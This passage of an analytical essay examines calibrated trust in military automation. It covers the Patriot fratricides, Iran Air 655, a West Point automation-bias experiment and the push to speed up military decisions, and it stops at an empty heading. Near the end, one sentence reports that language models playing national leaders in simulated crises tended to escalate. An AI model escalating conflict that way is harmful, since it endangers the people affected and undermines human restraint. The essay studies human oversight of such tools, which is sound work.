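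Of the 11 targets that American Patriot units fired on during the campaign, nine were ballistic missiles and two (18 per cent) were friendly aircraft. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) traces the crews' trust to the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot seemed to do well against Iraqi Scud missiles. Operational tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified what it was tracking, but developers did not fully fix the fault and the crews' training did not cover it. The Army's own inquiry criticised that training as rote drill, and the Army's personnel system tended to put inexperienced people in key crew positions.

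A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Letting the computer fight the battle was reasonable there. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in airspace full of friendly and civilian planes, where misidentification is much more likely. The Army had carried over trust that was justified for Safeguard but not for Patriot, which Lee and See would call poor specificity.

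Hawley has a stake in this account, because he had warned the Army about these problems in a paper written in 1992. But the British board reached the same view of the training. His account also makes it hard to attribute the accidents to a quirk of the operators' psychology, since nobody had shown the crews the record of errors they needed to calibrate their trust.

After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, took away their authority to fire even in self-defence. A battery often has too little time to ask permission before a ballistic missile lands, so in Hawley's view this took Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, no more ballistic missiles came. The command went from relying on the system too much to hardly relying on it at all, without learning much about when it was right.

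### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian military aircraft also used. Seven minutes later two of the ship's missiles hit the airliner, killing about 290 people. The ship's combat system, Aegis, tracks aircraft by radar and displays the results to a team of operators.

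Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this in favour of their own wrong judgement. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita also treat Aegis as a case of bias against automation. If they are right, algorithm aversion led to the deaths of 290 people.

The Navy's investigation, in the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), does not support the claim that operators rejected a correct machine identification, because there was none. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in endorsing the investigation that Aegis had never been advertised as able to identify types of aircraft, which remained a human job. Operators labelled the track themselves. One marked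 it "unknown-assumed enemy" as it left the coast, and another later tagged it as an F-14, a fighter that Iran flew.

Aegis had good data. Its tapes show the aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting an IFF code in the mode that civil aircraft use. Military aircraft can use that mode too, so the code suggested an airliner but did not prove it was one.

The mistaken F-14 identification came from a misread instrument. An identification supervisor queried the aircraft on a separate IFF display and saw a code that intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s. According to the investigators, the supervisor had selected the airliner near the runway and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. The display's listening window stayed over the airfield instead of following the airliner, so it could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The supervisor announced an F-14, and several others in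 the room believed it. This is closer to automation bias than to aversion, because the error began when the supervisor trusted the display's reading without knowing which aircraft it came from.

In the last minute, the officer coordinating the air picture reported that the aircraft was descending, when it was climbing past 12,000 feet. Navy doctors suggested that stress had led to "scenario fulfilment", in which people unconsciously bend new facts to fit what they expect. The captain's chief adviser on air defence could have seen the true altitude on the console directly in front, but passed on the false report and later said of the colleagues who made it, "I had no reason to doubt them." The large screens the captain was watching could not display live altitude.

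The aversion story is partly true. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, thought the captain might not have fired if the system's data had been the only source. More reliance on the machine might well have saved the airliner. But the officers never looked at the data, let alone weighed and rejected it, because they trusted people who had misread it.

Crowe doubted that correct reports would have changed the outcome, because the captain had less than five minutes to deal with an unidentified aircraft that was flying towards his ship during a gunfight and not answering warnings. Crowe may have been right, though his conclusion is convenient for the Navy. The captain of the frigate USS Sides, who was tracking the same aircraft from nearby, judged that it was no threat.

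Better equipment has not ended such accidents. In December 2024 a US Navy ship mistook an American F/A-18 for a Houthi missile and shot it down over the Red Sea (New Lines Magazine, *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*). Both aviators ejected safely. CAPSS (2026), an Indian research centre on air power, adds that the ship also fired at a second American jet, which dodged the missile, and that everyone involved had modern IFF and a shared data link.

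Inquiries of this kind cannot establish how often officers make mistakes, because nobody investigates the cases in which a label was correct and the officer believed it. To measure the error rate, researchers need to give people good and bad advice in known proportions and count how often they accept or reject each.

### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians who had taken the same test in 2022 as part of *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024), a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. To match the cadets, they picked civilians who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

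Participants had to say whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They began with five practice trials, which had clear pictures, no time limit and immediate feedback. They then did ten test trials, five easier and five harder, with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. In the hardest, one of the features was completely hidden, so participants could not verify the answer by eye.

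In most test trials the participant answered, received a recommendation, and then confirmed or changed the answer. Kahn and colleagues varied the recommendation in three respects:

- the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst;
- the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" (high confidence) or was still in testing and training (low confidence);
- the advice was right or wrong.

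That makes eight conditions. In the ninth, a message said that the team was out of contact, and the first answer stood.

For their main results, Kahn and colleagues used only the easier trials with AI advice, where a careful participant could work out the right answer. They counted participants as following the advice if they switched to it.

| | Cadets | Matched civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
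| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Switched to wrong advice, as an adjusted share of trials where the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The adjusted figures account for background in AI, attitudes to it, practice score, age and sex. On either measure, the cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as the civilians. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, and suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain this. They also conclude that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. The finding about bad advice is reasonably well supported, but the explanation for it is doubtful, and the finding about good advice is almost certainly an artefact of how they counted.

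#### Did nearly half of them reject good advice?

Kahn and colleagues say they looked at trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. The number of trials doesn't fit that description. Their summary statistics show how often each group received AI advice, from which one can work out how many easier trials had any AI advice at all:

236 cadets × 5 easier trials × 44 per cent ≈ 519

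702 civilians × 5 easier trials × 45 per cent ≈ 1,580

These are nearly identical to the 516 and 1,592 in the table, so the table appears to include every easier trial with AI advice, whether or not the advice contradicted anyone.

The advice was right in about half of the cadets' 516 trials, or 258. If cadets had truly rejected it 229 times, their first answer must have been wrong in at least 229 of those 258 trials, or 89 per cent. Guessing would be wrong half the time, and these cadets had been right 77 per cent of the time in practice. Most of the 229 "rejections" must therefore be cases where cadets had the right answer, saw that the AI agreed, and reasonably kept it. The same applies to the civilians.

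So the experiment gives no usable rate of algorithm aversion. It doesn't show that aversion is more common than automation bias, or that cadets and civilians are equally prone to it. Testing either claim would require the number of trials in which a participant's first answer was wrong and the AI's advice was right, which is the denominator of relative AI reliance.

#### Were the cadets better calibrated, or better at the task?

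The same flaw affects the automation bias figures, but here it probably makes the civilians look better than they were. A trial counts as automation bias only if the person switches from a right answer to a wrong one, and civilians' first answers were wrong more often. As a rough correction, we can assume that first answers in the easier trials were as accurate as in practice. The cadets would then have started with the right answer in about 199 of their 258 trials with wrong advice, and they abandoned it in 20, or 10 per cent of the 199. The civilians would have started with the right answer in about 414 of 796 and abandoned it in 143, or 35 per cent. Time pressure will have changed these numbers somewhat, but the cadets did resist wrong advice better, and by more than the published figures suggest.

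That doesn't mean they understood AI better. A person who can see that the wing tips are square can ignore an algorithm that implies they are round without knowing anything about automation bias. During practice, the civilians got only 52 per cent right on a question with two possible answers, even with clear pictures, feedback and all the time they wanted. Many of them either hadn't understood the task or weren't trying, and it is quite reasonable for someone who is guessing to follow the algorithm.

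Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and found that the scores did not predict automation bias. This is their best reply, but it has two weaknesses. The practice scores are based on five questions, so they measure skill crudely. Low skill also affects the outcome in opposite ways. It makes people less sure of a right answer, so they give it up more easily, but it also leaves them with fewer right answers to give up. These effects could cancel out, making skill appear not to matter when it matters a good deal.

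The groups differed in other ways too. The civilians came from nine countries and the cadets from one academy. Of the cadets, 72 per cent were men, against 43 per cent of the civilians. The civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap is harmless because recognising aircraft does not depend on technology. They are right about recognising aircraft, but a student told in 2025 that advice comes from "an AI algorithm" has probably had several years of seeing chatbots make things up. Testing a new sample of civilians would be an inexpensive way to settle the matter.

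#### What the cadets did with confidence

Cadets switched their answers in 8.5 per cent of high-confidence trials and 4.6 per cent of low-confidence ones, while it made hardly any difference to them whether the adviser was a human or an AI. The civilians barely responded to the confidence description at all. (The summary statistics give overall switching rates about twice as high as the ones Kahn and colleagues discuss, so the ratio is safer to quote than the levels.)

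Kahn and colleagues read this as a sign of good calibration. But they assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the one still in training. Considering how thoroughly a tool has been tested is a good habit, but the cadets matched their reliance to a description that had no bearing on accuracy in this experiment. An officer reading a supplier's brochure is in the same position, and the Patriot crews had also heard that their system was reliable.

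On the attitude questions, cadets were more likely than civilians both to see many benefits in AI and to call it dangerous. On balance, cadets disagreed that AI was more accurate than people, while civilians agreed. Yet the two groups' overall trust scores were almost the same, 0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. Despite these similar scores, they behaved quite differently when the advice was bad, which is another reason not to judge reliance by questionnaire.

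Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. If so, the evidence is thin, as they acknowledge: 20 errors by students who had yet to command anyone, in a task with nothing at stake. The course director gave the students bonus points for finishing the survey, regardless of their answers. Kahn and colleagues want the test repeated with sergeants and mid-career officers. Ranes and colleagues did study serving operators, in a small simulator study of Army aviators, but they measured how much the aviators used automation, not whether they could tell good advice from bad.

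### A little knowledge

Horowitz and Kahn's original survey found that automation bias varied with people's background in AI. People with the least background were slightly averse to the algorithm, those with a little were the most inclined to rely on it too much, and the tendency levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their own competence.

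If the curve is real, a one-day introduction to AI could leave a staff worse off than no training, by moving sceptics into the overconfident middle. But the upper end of the scale is unreliable. Only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both factual questions about AI correctly, so a high score mostly reflected familiarity and experience. Experience included having used a translation app or a voice assistant, which people can do often without learning anything about how a classifier fails.

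The West Point comparison does not reproduce the curve, since background in AI had no detectable effect on automation bias there. This is weak evidence against the curve, because the analysis tested for a linear relationship, and a tendency that rises and then falls can look flat in such a test.

Senior officers seem to be more selective about trusting AI than talk of blind faith suggests, at least when surveyed about hypothetical cases. In October 2023 Paul Lushenko, a US Army lieutenant colonel, surveyed nearly 100 officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, the schools from which the US draws its generals and admirals. As he reports for the Modern War Institute, each officer read nine scenarios about a new AI-enhanced military technology and rated their trust in working with it from 1 to 5. Lushenko randomly varied nine attributes of the technology so he could estimate how much each affected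 trust.

Officers trusted the technology more if its purpose was nonlethal, a human supervised it, and it rarely misidentified targets. They also trusted it more if it reduced civilian deaths, protected their own forces, helped the mission, and was used in compliance with international law. Telling them that China or Russia was adopting similar systems did not make up for a lack of oversight. One officer wanted "precision above 95% accuracy" from any strike system without a human to hold accountable, a demand that is less strict than it sounds, as the radar example showed.

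Lushenko then gave the scenarios to nearly 500 cadets training as officers at universities around the country. They trusted the technology more than their future commanders did, and were more willing to accept a system that misidentified targets if it helped the mission. This doesn't contradict the West Point result, because that study found that cadets resisted more bad advice than civilians their own age, while Lushenko compared cadets with officers a generation older.

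Lushenko's survey measured what people say about hypothetical systems, and he acknowledges that his war-college sample was one of convenience. The survey is more useful for predicting which systems officers will object to buying than for predicting what they'll do with a system once they have it.

### Older experiments with simulated command posts

Researchers studied these errors in command and control well before today's tools existed. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) had 18 people use decision aids to match weapons to targets in a simulation. Some aids recommended what to do, while another only organised the relevant information. All of them sped up decisions when they worked. When an aid failed, its users made worse decisions. The study tested two levels of reliability. At the higher level, failures did more damage when the aid made recommendations than when it only organised information.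 At the lower level, failures of both kinds of aid did damage.

A likely reason is that a person given a recommendation can act on it without checking the facts behind it. Someone given a well-organised list of distances and weapons still has to think, and may notice an odd entry. On this evidence, the course-of-action generators that armed forces are now buying are riskier than the fusion tools that feed them, even if both make mistakes equally often.

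Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) studied a device much like the one that failed on the Tornado. Soldiers point it at a target, and it reports a friend if the target's transponder replies. If nothing replies, it reports "unknown", which may mean an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose transponder is broken. The 24 participants used it at different levels of reliability, and the half who knew the level adjusted their reliance more appropriately. Participants who trusted the device's answers more also relied on them more, and this link was closer than in the wider literature on trust and dependence.

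Both experiments were small and used simple aids whose error rates the researchers had fixed in advance. Nobody can tell an officer how often a language model will be wrong on new questions. The users' psychology has presumably changed less than the machines have.

### Why a more reliable tool can let more errors through

One would expect a better tool to mean fewer mistakes. It usually does mean fewer mistakes by the tool. What gets past the officer also depends on how many of those mistakes the officer catches. If the tool is right a share r of the time, and the officer catches a share c of its errors, then out of N recommendations

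errors that get through = N × (1 − r) × (1 − c)

Unfortunately, c tends to fall as r rises. The invented figures below illustrate the effect this can have over 1,000 recommendations.

| Tool is right | Tool's errors | Share the officer catches | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 90% | 20 |
| 95% | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 99% | 10 | 0% | 10 |

Raising the tool's accuracy from 80 to 95 per cent has made the officer and the tool perform slightly worse together. At 99 per cent they perform better than at either lower level, but the officer no longer contributes anything.

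One reason c would fall is that checking a more reliable tool stops being worth the time. To find the expected benefit of a check, multiply the chance that the tool is wrong by the chance that the check finds the error and by the loss if the error is missed. The check is worthwhile if this benefit exceeds the effort it takes. Suppose that a check takes one minute and finds nine errors in ten, and that an uncaught error in a routine report wastes 15 minutes. If the tool is right 80 per cent of the time, a check saves an average of 0.2 × 0.9 × 15 = 2.7 minutes, which is more than the minute it takes. If the tool is right 95 per cent of the time, a check saves only about 40 seconds, so it is reasonable for an officer to stop checking.

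Skipping checks is much harder to justify when an error could kill someone. But people form their habits on hundreds of routine reports, and a platform that uses the same screen for supply returns and for targets gives them no obvious cue to start checking. An officer who no longer checks also won't notice if the tool gets worse, say after an update or a change in enemy tactics.

Experiments support the general pattern. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people consistently made more automation bias errors with a tool that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Kahn and colleagues conclude that higher accuracy increases automation bias. It may, but the tools differed in how steady their accuracy was as well as in their average accuracy, so perhaps occasional drops in accuracy keep people alert.

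Hawley saw the same thing in Patriot units, where long stretches of good performance bred complacency. He gives two more reasons why people stop catching errors. Watching for something that rarely happens is hard mental work, and people are bad at sustaining it. They also lose the skill they need. An operator who used to identify aircraft by hand and now watches a computer do it gets less practice, and is therefore slower to notice that something is wrong and to take over.

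People may also respond to a safer tool by taking bigger risks. *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, a War on the Rocks commentary by two serving officers and a researcher, cites drivers with anti-lock brakes, who went faster and followed other cars more closely. It acknowledges that later research found the link between safety measures and risk-taking less clear-cut than the economist who proposed it had thought. In a headquarters, a commander might approve strikes closer to friendly troops because the common operating picture has been accurate all week.

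Errors of omission deserve more attention here than they have had. An officer can doubt bad advice that appears on the screen, but when a detector misses a vehicle, nothing appears that could prompt doubt. The better the detector's record, the less reason the officer has to search the imagery again. The West Point experiment could not measure these errors because every participant had to give an answer before the AI offered one.

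Keeping a human in charge of the machine does not solve the problem by itself. After the 2003 shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant at the right time in a job that consists of "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". After another decade of work on Patriot, Hawley answered that it is unreasonable to expect people in that position to supervise reliably, and that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

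## The argument for faster decisions against adversaries with shorter command chains

Armed forces know that people in a hurry make these mistakes, but they still buy tools meant to speed up decisions, mainly because they want to decide faster than the enemy. American forces "must make decisions faster than any adversary", according to Henley (2026) in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, an official account of a trial of AI planning software. The Marine Corps has taught since 1989, in its manual *Warfighting*, that whoever consistently decides and acts faster "gains a tremendous, often decisive advantage". *Creating Effective Command and Control*, also from the U.S. Marine Corps, uses that line as an epigraph.

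Some officials add that adversaries can already make decisions faster. In *NATO's Land Forces*, a 2016 article, US Army general Nicholson listed speed of decision among Russia's tactical advantages. Russia's "unitary chain of command" could act quickly, while NATO needed all 28 of its members at the time to agree.

The full argument has four premises:

1. Some adversaries pass a decision through fewer levels of approval, so they decide sooner.
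2. The side that decides sooner gains an advantage.
3. Much of one's own delay is staff work that AI can shorten.
4. Decisions do not get worse by more than the speed is worth.

Officials seldom state the fourth premise, but without it the others show only that speed is useful. Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, came close to stating it when he wrote, in the AI strategy he signed for the Pentagon in January 2026, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). But he was writing about how quickly the armed forces adopt AI, and he estimated neither risk. A presidential memorandum that June also put speed of adoption ahead of caution, according to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026).

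Adopting software quickly does not necessarily make a force decide faster, and it may make trust harder to calibrate. Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, so officers would have to keep learning what mistakes each new model makes. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticizes his strategy for measuring success by how fast technology spreads instead of how reliable it is. That is slightly unfair, since Hegseth also asked for measures of "mission impact", but the public text sets no measure of how often the tools are wrong.

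### Whose chain is shorter?

People who accept the first premise often explain speed in opposite ways. Nicholson thought Russia was quick because one person at the top could give the order. Small Wars Journal's *Decentralize or Defeat* (2026), an essay by the former intelligence analyst Jared Martin, argues that Ukraine's drone units are quick because they need no order from the top. Both can be right, because Nicholson meant a government's decision to use force and Martin meant a platoon's decision to hit a vehicle. Anyone who wants to copy the faster side therefore has to know which decision they want to speed up.

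The delay depends on how many levels a request passes through, how long it waits at each one, and whether the person on the spot has to ask at all. A request that spends two minutes at each of five headquarters gets an answer in ten minutes, while a request to a single headquarters may take until morning if the general is asleep. A platoon that already has permission doesn't wait, however many levels are above it.

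NATO is almost certainly slower than Russia at making national decisions. Air University's *Russia Conflict NATO Bureaucracy and Allied Constraints* explains that NATO's council works by consensus, without voting. Nicholson estimated that Russia could move about 35,000 troops to the alliance's border within 48 hours. NATO's spearhead force of 8,000 would begin to deploy within five to seven days, and only after a unanimous resolution. But much of this gap comes from geography and transport. The Russian troops were already nearby, and one of Nicholson's remedies was to store American tanks in Europe in advance. He also noted that individual allies could send their own troops without waiting for the rest.

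A short command chain at the top also leaves fewer people who can object to a decision. Defense One (2026) reported that Admiral Pierre Vandier, who heads NATO's transformation command, warned that Russia might make another "miscalculation" like its 2022 invasion of Ukraine if the alliance changes too slowly. Few people in Moscow had the power to question that invasion, and it went badly.

At lower levels, centralised command usually slows decisions because units have to wait for approval. Several Russian generals died near the front in the first weeks of the invasion of Ukraine. By most Western accounts, they had gone there because their subordinates would not or could not act without them. Russia's leaders also seem to think their headquarters are too slow. The Jamestown Foundation's *The Revolution in Russian Military Decision-Making* describes reforms designed to let them act faster than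 a future adversary.

China's arrangement looks slower still on paper. In a Chinese brigade, the commander shares authority with a political commissar of equal rank, and a Communist Party committee that includes both makes the important decisions. The Soviet Union once had commissars with similar powers, but in October 1942, during the battle of Stalingrad, it gave sole authority to commanders. Chinese regulations let a unit's leading officers act at once in an emergency and report to the committee afterwards. The commander and commissar can also decide quickly when they agree. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so outsiders can only guess how the system would perform under pressure, but shared authority is no reason to expect a Chinese brigade to decide faster than an American one.

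Small armed groups have short command chains. A cell of six fighters can plan an ambush in one brief meeting, and cheap technology has made such groups more dangerous. Milley, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Schmidt, a former head of Google, note that insurgents in Myanmar and Sudan now fight with unmanned vehicles and algorithms. But a small cell is quick mainly because it has little to coordinate. It has no aircraft to keep clear of its mortar fire and no allies to consult. Its leaders may still be very slow to change its orders, as Osama bin Laden was when he ran al-Qaeda by courier from a house in Pakistan.

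Ukraine's drone units are a more useful comparison because they belong to a large national army with many levels of command. Martin describes platoons and companies that find a target, strike it and check the result within minutes, without asking a higher headquarters. Software such as Delta and Kropyva shares what they see with neighbouring units. The drone units are fast largely because they have permission to act, which a government can give its own troops without buying any AI.

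### What deciding first gains

Boyd's reasoning started with fighter aircraft. A pilot who can switch between manoeuvres faster than the opponent can follow soon has the opponent reacting to where the aircraft used to be. Boyd called such switches "fast transients". He applied the idea to conflict in general in his slides, which Slightly East of New's *Boyd's Big Ideas* (2010) reproduces. He argued that a side with a "faster tempo or rhythm" looks ambiguous to its enemies, who become confused because they can't form a picture that matches events.

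The U.S. Marine Corps' *Command and Control* adds that the slower side falls further behind with each decision cycle, so even a small lead can become decisive if the faster side exploits it repeatedly. France in 1940 is the classic example. The French supreme commander's headquarters had no radio, and by the time his orders reached the front, German tanks had often moved on.

A lead in decision speed compounds only if each quick decision produces a quick action. This is nearly automatic in a dogfight, but a division that decides on Tuesday instead of Thursday to cross a river gains little if its bridging equipment doesn't arrive until Friday.

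Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, collects the objections to Boyd's OODA (observe, orient, decide, act) loop. Critics think that it has little to offer outside air combat, for example in nuclear brinkmanship, civil wars or insurgencies, and that nobody can test it properly. The second objection is more serious, because a historian can describe the winner of any war as having completed the loop faster, so the theory risks explaining every outcome.

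Boyd's defenders reply that his critics, and many of his admirers, have misread him. Passages in TaoSecurity's *Not So Fast! Boyd OODA Looping Is More Than Speed* (2015) argue that relative tempo and variety of rhythm matter, and above all the ability to adapt while denying that ability to the enemy. On this reading, a headquarters that always acts as soon as its software produces a plan becomes predictable. Johnson notes that Boyd also expected higher levels of command to work at a slower rhythm than lower ones, so that the whole force would stay cohesive. This is a reason not to ask a corps to decide as fast as a drone crew.

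The defenders seem to read Boyd correctly, but the simpler reading has been more influential. *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption* notes that his cycle underpins the Pentagon's scheme for joint all-domain command and control, which is meant to connect all the services' sensors and weapons.

Waiting can also win battles. In April 1943, German forces were preparing to attack a bulge in the Soviet line around Kursk. Stalin was inclined to strike first, but Marshal Georgy Zhukov persuaded him to let the Germans attack first. The Red Army spent almost three months digging trenches and laying mines. Hitler put off the attack so that new tanks could reach the front, and his army lost the battle. Both sides waited, but the Soviets made better use of the time. Zhukov had also decided early that the Red Army should wait. According to the Marine Corps manual, commanders should be willing to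 "bide time when the situation calls for patience".

The second premise is therefore true of only some fights. It is most plausible when a target is about to disappear or an attack is about to land, and least plausible when new information is arriving quickly and the opportunity will last. The British Tornado over Kuwait partly fits the second case, because waiting a little longer would probably have corrected the label, though the Patriot crew could not have known that.

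### How much of the delay is staff work

Military staffs certainly do a lot of work that could be cut. In *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, Matei and Reed (2025) describe planners who reconcile spreadsheets by hand and briefings that can't keep up with events. They cite public reports that Maven cut the time needed to turn satellite images into strike recommendations from 12 hours to under a minute. Balis and O'Neill complain that armies are still organised much like those that followed Napoleon's, with too many people doing jobs that machines do better and faster. According to an Asia Times article, headquarters have grown so large that coordinating the staff has become a problem in itself. In Air Force trials, planning also took much less time.

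But a faster staff doesn't always mean a faster decision. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the trial that Henley described, pointed out that an Air Force battle manager "doesn't have the authority to execute a space or cyber effect". The software can prepare better options sooner, but they then go to a commander elsewhere who has that authority, and the software doesn't shorten the time that commander takes to answer.

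AI does even less to reduce political delay, because it can't make a reluctant parliament agree. General Philip Breedlove, NATO's top commander when the alliance set up its spearhead force, said such a force needs "a very high readiness decision-making system", according to Stars and Stripes' *Politics of deployment pose challenge for NATO's new spearhead force*. A proposal in The Strategist would have NATO agree on thresholds beforehand, so that a hostile act triggers a proportionate response without a fresh debate. That could save days without using AI.

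Martin van Creveld, a historian quoted in the Marine Corps manual, thought that an organisation with too little information for its task has only two remedies. It can process more information, or it can reorganise itself and the task so that it needs less. Buying AI for headquarters is an example of the first, and letting platoons choose their own targets is an example of the second. The third premise looks stronger than it is because it leaves out the second remedy.

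Better networks can also lengthen the chain of command. Brookings' *Tactical Generals* describes how networks and unmanned systems bring senior commanders closer to the battlefield than ever before. Matei and Reed, who favour AI in command, worry that this will tempt senior commanders to hover over every tactical decision. A captain who knows that a general is watching the same drone feed may well wait for the general's opinion, which adds a level of approval that isn't on the organisation chart.

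AI tools that speed up staff work can be worth having even if the commander decides no sooner. After air force chiefs at a conference in Dubai called for shorter chains of command, Mick Ryan, a retired Australian major general, said he expected armed forces to sometimes use AI to slow a decision down and leave more room for strategic thought (Gosselin-Malo, 2023, *Top air force officials ponder new leadership styles as AI takes root*). If software drafts a plan in one hour instead of ten, the commander can spend some of the nine hours saved looking for flaws in it.

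### What the extra levels do

Martin wants American officers to give up "institutional ego" and let junior commanders decide. But he concedes that the layered system he criticises gave high confidence in targets and "minimized fratricide and escalation risks". He offers no figures on how often Ukrainian platoons hit their own side or the wrong building, so he can't show that their speed was worth the extra mistakes. The platoons may well have had no choice, given how hard the Russians were pressing them.

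People at each level of approval tend to know something that those below them do not. A drone crew can see soldiers outside a building, while a legal adviser at a higher headquarters can check a list of protected sites and find that the building is a clinic. A company knows where its own troops are, but its neighbour's patrol may appear only on the brigade's map. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado had a poor link to battalion headquarters, so its approval chain that night was, in practice, very short.

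Political control needs a different justification, because senior leaders don't necessarily know more about the target. A captain may be right that a missile launcher just across a border is a lawful and easy target. But the government should decide whether to risk war with the neighboring country, because it answers to voters for the result.

Allied consent takes the longest to get and may be the most valuable. Nicholson, who complained about the delay, also wrote that NATO's decisions carry the legitimacy of 28 nations acting together. Consent also brings troops, airfields and permission to fly over other countries. Russia can act alone partly because it has few allies, a constraint it is trying to overcome, according to the Air University article.

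Accuracy is also a good reason to have fewer levels of command. According to the Marine Corps manual, every person who passes on a report distorts it a little as well as delaying it. People who see an event themselves also have a sense of how uncertain it was, but that sense is usually lost as the report moves up the chain. The manual warns that this loss is especially dangerous when technology displays information impressively, because the information then looks more reliable than it is. A commander four levels up may therefore trust a symbol on the map more than the analyst who put it there does.

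Extra levels also catch fewer errors if everyone relies on the same software. Suppose a mistaken target passes through three headquarters, each with an even chance of spotting the mistake. If they check independently, one mistake in eight gets through. If all three look at the same screen and share the same blind spot, the second and third checks add nothing, and half the mistakes get through. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, call the wider problem "algorithmic monoculture", in which shared models reduce the variety of judgement that helps people notice deception and surprise. An army in this position could lose most of the benefit of a long chain while still suffering all the delay. It would be better to remove one of the duplicate checks and give another headquarters a separate source of information.

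Faster tools can make decisions worse without anyone making an obvious mistake. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2026) describes a system that filters out other possibilities and shows the commander a single "best" target, which the commander can reject but not weigh against alternatives. Calibrated trust doesn't entirely solve this problem, because an officer may know exactly how often the top recommendation is right and still not know that a better option was ranked second. The commentary recommends that doctrine require systems to show competing hypotheses and alternative targets, even if this slows decisions.

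### When both sides speed up

An enemy can buy faster tools too. Johnson cites researchers who argue in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's official newspaper, that AI will automate the decision cycle. Each side can therefore believe it is the one in danger of falling behind.

According to the Marine Corps manual, only speed relative to the enemy matters. If so, when both sides halve their decision times, neither gains an advantage, and each has half as long to notice its own mistakes. As a hypothetical example of how quickly this can matter, suppose that each country's sensors sometimes report an attack that isn't happening, and that its analysts expose half of the remaining false alarms every five minutes.

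| Time each side allows before responding | False alarms still believed at that point |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1.6% |
| 15 minutes | 12.5% |
| 10 minutes | 25% |
| 5 minutes | 50% |

If both sides cut their response time from 30 minutes to 10, neither gains a lead, but each becomes 16 times as likely to respond to a given false alarm. Neither can safely go back to 30 minutes on its own, because it would then be the slower side.

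If AI also helped analysts expose false alarms faster, cutting the five minutes in the example to under two, a 10-minute response would be about as safe as a 30-minute response had been. The danger therefore depends on whether the tools shorten checking as much as they shorten the other steps, and armies have mostly bought them to shorten the other steps.

*Army of None*, a book by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, opens with the best-known near miss, on the night of 26 September 1983, when Soviet satellites reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real first strike would involve far more than five, so he reported a malfunction. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. Petrov had only minutes, but that was enough time to reason about what an attack should look like.

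Countries also need time to show restraint. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. President Kennedy's advisers had already agreed in principle to bomb a missile site if this happened. Kennedy chose to wait, and the next day Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. A pre-agreed response of the kind proposed in The Strategist would have removed the delay that Kennedy turned out to need. One of Khrushchev's letters took about half a day to reach Washington and be translated. The two governments set up a direct line the following year, but faster communication helps only if leaders wait long enough to read the messages.

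Scharre, writing in Foreign Policy (2018), fears a "flash war", similar to the flash crashes in which trading programs react to each other and prices collapse within minutes. In the US flash crash of May 2010, prices began to recover after an exchange automatically paused trading in a key contract for five seconds. Countries at war have no exchange that can pause them both, which is part of why the comparison is alarming. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* describes the extreme case, "hyperwar", in which both sides respond almost instantly and human decisions nearly disappear from the cycle. Language models playing national leaders in simulated crises have also tended to escalate, which makes it risky to rely on another model for restraint.

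No war is known to have started this way. The evidence consists of near misses, an analogy with finance and some fairly simple reasoning about incentives. This risk is still the strongest objection to the fourth premise, because the danger comes from how the other side responds, and a headquarters could miss it entirely if it checked only that its own decisions were as good as before.

### When delay is itself a decision

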